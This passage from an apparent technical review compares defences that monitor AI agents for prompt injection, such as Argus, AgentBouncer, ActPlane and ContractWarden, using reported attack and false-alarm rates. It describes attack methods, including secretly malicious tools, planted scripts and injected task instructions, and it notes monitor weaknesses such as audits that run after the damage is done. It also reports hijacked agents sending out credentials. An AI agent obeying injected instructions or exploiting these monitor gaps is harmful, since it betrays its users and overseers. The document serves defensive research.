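| DataSentinel | 22.2% | 100.0% | 20.9% |
| A warning to ignore instructions in tool outputs | 3.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
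| Markers around tool outputs | 2.7% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| None | 2.7% | 98.4% | Not applicable |

DataSentinel is a 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to recognise malicious documents and withhold them from the agent. It classifies each document without information about the user's task or what the agent does afterwards. Argus stopped almost three times as many attacks as DataSentinel and raised no false alarms. This is good evidence that watching actions can work better than checking text, at least for an agent with a shell and a model that follows almost any instruction. But DataSentinel is only one classifier, and detectors differed widely on the same text in Liu's tests.

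CaMeL also restricts what the agent can do, but it works inside the application. It replaces the agent's tool-calling loop with an interpreter that tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against a policy. Argus stopped 77 of the 126 attacks and CaMeL stopped 69, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The difference in completed tasks is much clearer. Argus also works with an existing agent, whereas a developer would have to rebuild the agent around CaMeL.

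### What the Argus study doesn't test

Argus uses the text of the user's request but never receives a prompt detector's alert, so the study can't show whether adding such alerts would help. The study also doesn't include a version of Argus that enforces fixed rules without reading the request, so it can't separate the benefit of linking actions to the request from the benefit of blocking risky operations in the kernel.

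All the tests used one kind of agent on a virtual machine, with one task at a time, but the support assistant serves many customers from one process. Argus keeps one set of permissions for each agent's process tree and adds to it with each accepted message, so one customer's request could widen what the assistant may do for everyone else. A tool that had read a secret would also pass its mark to the assistant through its output, and every command the assistant started later, for any customer, would inherit that mark. Running each session in its own container would avoid both problems.

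Argus takes about 21 milliseconds to attach to an agent, but Kashyap and colleagues don't report how long it holds operations while waiting for a language model's decision. A customer in a live chat could notice that wait.

### A larger test of system-call checks

Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, tested a similar idea on 340 attacks against a coding agent. They took 85 goals, such as stealing data or deleting a system file, and gave the attacker four ways to pursue each one:

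- an instruction added to the task description
- a tool that does its advertised job and secretly runs the attack
- a malicious script already on the machine, with an instruction to run it
- code in the project that attacks when the agent runs the tests

AgentBouncer holds system calls until it decides whether to allow them. Fixed rules and earlier decisions settle nearly all of them. A language model judges the rest by whether each is safe and needed for the user's task. If the model rejects a call, the call fails with a permission error and the process can continue, so AgentBouncer interferes even less than Argus does.

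| Defence | What it checks | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tool calls with something blocked | Tasks solved with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.4% | Not applicable | 71.5% |
| Llama Guard 4, on the prompt | The initial prompt | 84.1% | Not applicable | 75.3% |
| Llama Guard 4, on tool calls | The initial prompt and each tool call | 11.5% | 71.6% | 1.2% |
| AgentSentinel | System events and the task | 33.8% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
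| AgentBouncer | System calls and the task | 10.6% | 3.4% | 72.9% |

Llama Guard looks for harmful topics, so an injection detector might have caught more of the attacks that put instructions in the task description, half of which got past the prompt check. It couldn't have done much about the secretly malicious tools, because nothing in the prompt shows what they do. All 85 attacks using those tools succeeded when Llama Guard checked only the prompt, compared with 6 under AgentBouncer.

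Applying Llama Guard to every tool call stopped about as many attacks as AgentBouncer did, but only by blocking most of the agent's work, so the agent solved almost none of its tasks.

The results also show why a defence should hold an operation before it runs instead of reacting afterwards. AgentSentinel killed the offending process after all the damage was done in 24 attacks, and after part of it was done in another 37. In one case it correctly identified the deletion of a password file, but the file was already gone.

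AgentBouncer raised the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds. That delay is tolerable for a coding agent working in the background but would be hard to accept in customer support. AgentBouncer made about 28,000 decisions per task, and the language model handled about eight of them.

Joos and Pradel also tried AgentBouncer without the language model, so it refused everything the fixed rules didn't allow. No attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8% of its tasks. Some judgment about the task is useful when the agent's work varies this much. But the experiment removed the model entirely, so it doesn't show how well the same model would judge system calls without seeing the user's request.

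### Who decides what the agent may do

Argus derives its permissions from the user's request. Three other systems also watch or control what an agent does at the level of the operating system, but their rules come from elsewhere:

| System | Source of the rules | Main weakness of that source |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSentinel | Preset rules, plus a language model that reads the task and the system events | An injection can influence the task record that the model reads |
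| ActPlane | The agent, within limits loaded before it starts | An injection can influence the rules that the agent writes |
| ContractWarden | A person, who approves a model's proposals | Somebody has to review each task |

In *AgentSentinel*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that their system stopped an average of 79.6% of attacks across 60 scenarios. It stopped 66% in Joos and Pradel's test, which used different attacks. Hu and colleagues say the system suspends a sensitive operation until an audit finishes, but Joos and Pradel found that the audit came after the operation.

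ActPlane (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent turn written instructions into rules that the kernel can enforce. For example, an agent told to run the tests before committing its changes can write a rule that blocks the commit until the tests pass. The agent can add restrictions but can't weaken the rules loaded before it started, and only those earlier rules are meant to withstand a hijacked agent.

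In one ActPlane experiment, a separate model wrote the earlier rules from the task description alone. Completing each of the 361 requested tasks involved something unsafe, such as sending out credentials. Without a defence, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them, and ActPlane prevented 78 of those outcomes. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. Argus would probably do poorly on the same tasks because it treats the request as permission, whereas this experiment used it as a warning about what to block.

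Another ActPlane experiment is relevant to whether an agent can continue after a block. It replayed 114 violations of project rules, most of which weren't attacks. The agent corrected its course in 86 cases when the kernel's refusal came with an explanation, compared with 27 when it came with only an error message. When a language model checked each tool call before it ran, the agent corrected its course in 44 cases. An agent that can't tell why a command failed may try another way to do the same thing, so Argus might work better if it explained its interventions clearly.

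In *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes one of three settings for each protected file or folder: allow, deny, or "no egress", which lets a process read the file but then stops it from using the network. A person makes the final choice before the task starts. The system passed each of its 19 security tests in all 30 runs. These tests show that the kernel enforces the settings correctly, but they don't measure how many injections the system would stop in practice, which also depends on people choosing the right settings.

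The shop couldn't ask someone to approve a contract for every customer's question, but it might be able to reuse one contract for all of them, since no customer's request should require the pod's ServiceAccount token. ContractWarden slowed file-heavy workloads by 12% to 13% on a virtual machine and by 36% to 62% on a physical one, but an assistant that spends most of its time waiting for a model would probably slow down much less.

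### The missing three-way comparison

No published trial appears to compare prompt alerts alone, container alerts alone and both together on the same sessions. Kashyap and colleagues ran DataSentinel and Argus separately, and Joos and Pradel also ran each defence separately.

The published totals still give a rough idea of what a combination could have achieved on ORBIT. With GPT-5.1, DataSentinel stopped 28 of the 126 attacks and Argus stopped 77. Suppose each system would have stopped the same attacks when running alongside the other:

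| Rule | Attacks stopped | Harmless scenarios with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel alone | 28 | 9 of 43 |
| Argus alone | 77 | 0 of 43 |
| Act when either one objects | 77 to 105 | 9 of 43 |
| Act only when both object | 0 to 28 | 0 of 43 |

The ranges are wide because nobody has reported which attacks both systems stopped. Adding DataSentinel would be valuable despite its false alarms if it mostly caught attacks that Argus missed, but it would add only false alarms if it caught the same ones. Requiring both systems to agree would have been a poor choice in this test because Argus raised no false alarms for DataSentinel to filter out.

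The closest existing experiment is by King and colleagues, who used the 4,047 recorded agent sessions described earlier. They tested four families of detector on application records (such as prompts and model messages), on kernel records, and on both together. Using both generally worked better than using either alone. The detectors also worked on a different agent program and on kinds of attack absent from their training data.

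That result supports the idea that the two sources contain different information. A detector that reads both sets of records can combine faint signs that neither a prompt detector nor a container rule would report. But a console that joins finished alerts doesn't receive those signs, so it may gain less.

A direct trial would run a prompt detector and a container security tool on the same sessions and record which raised an alert in each one. It could then compare the attacks caught by each tool, by either and by both, at the same number of false alarms. The trial would need thousands of harmless sessions, because attacks are rare in real traffic and even a small false-alarm rate can make the alerts unusable.
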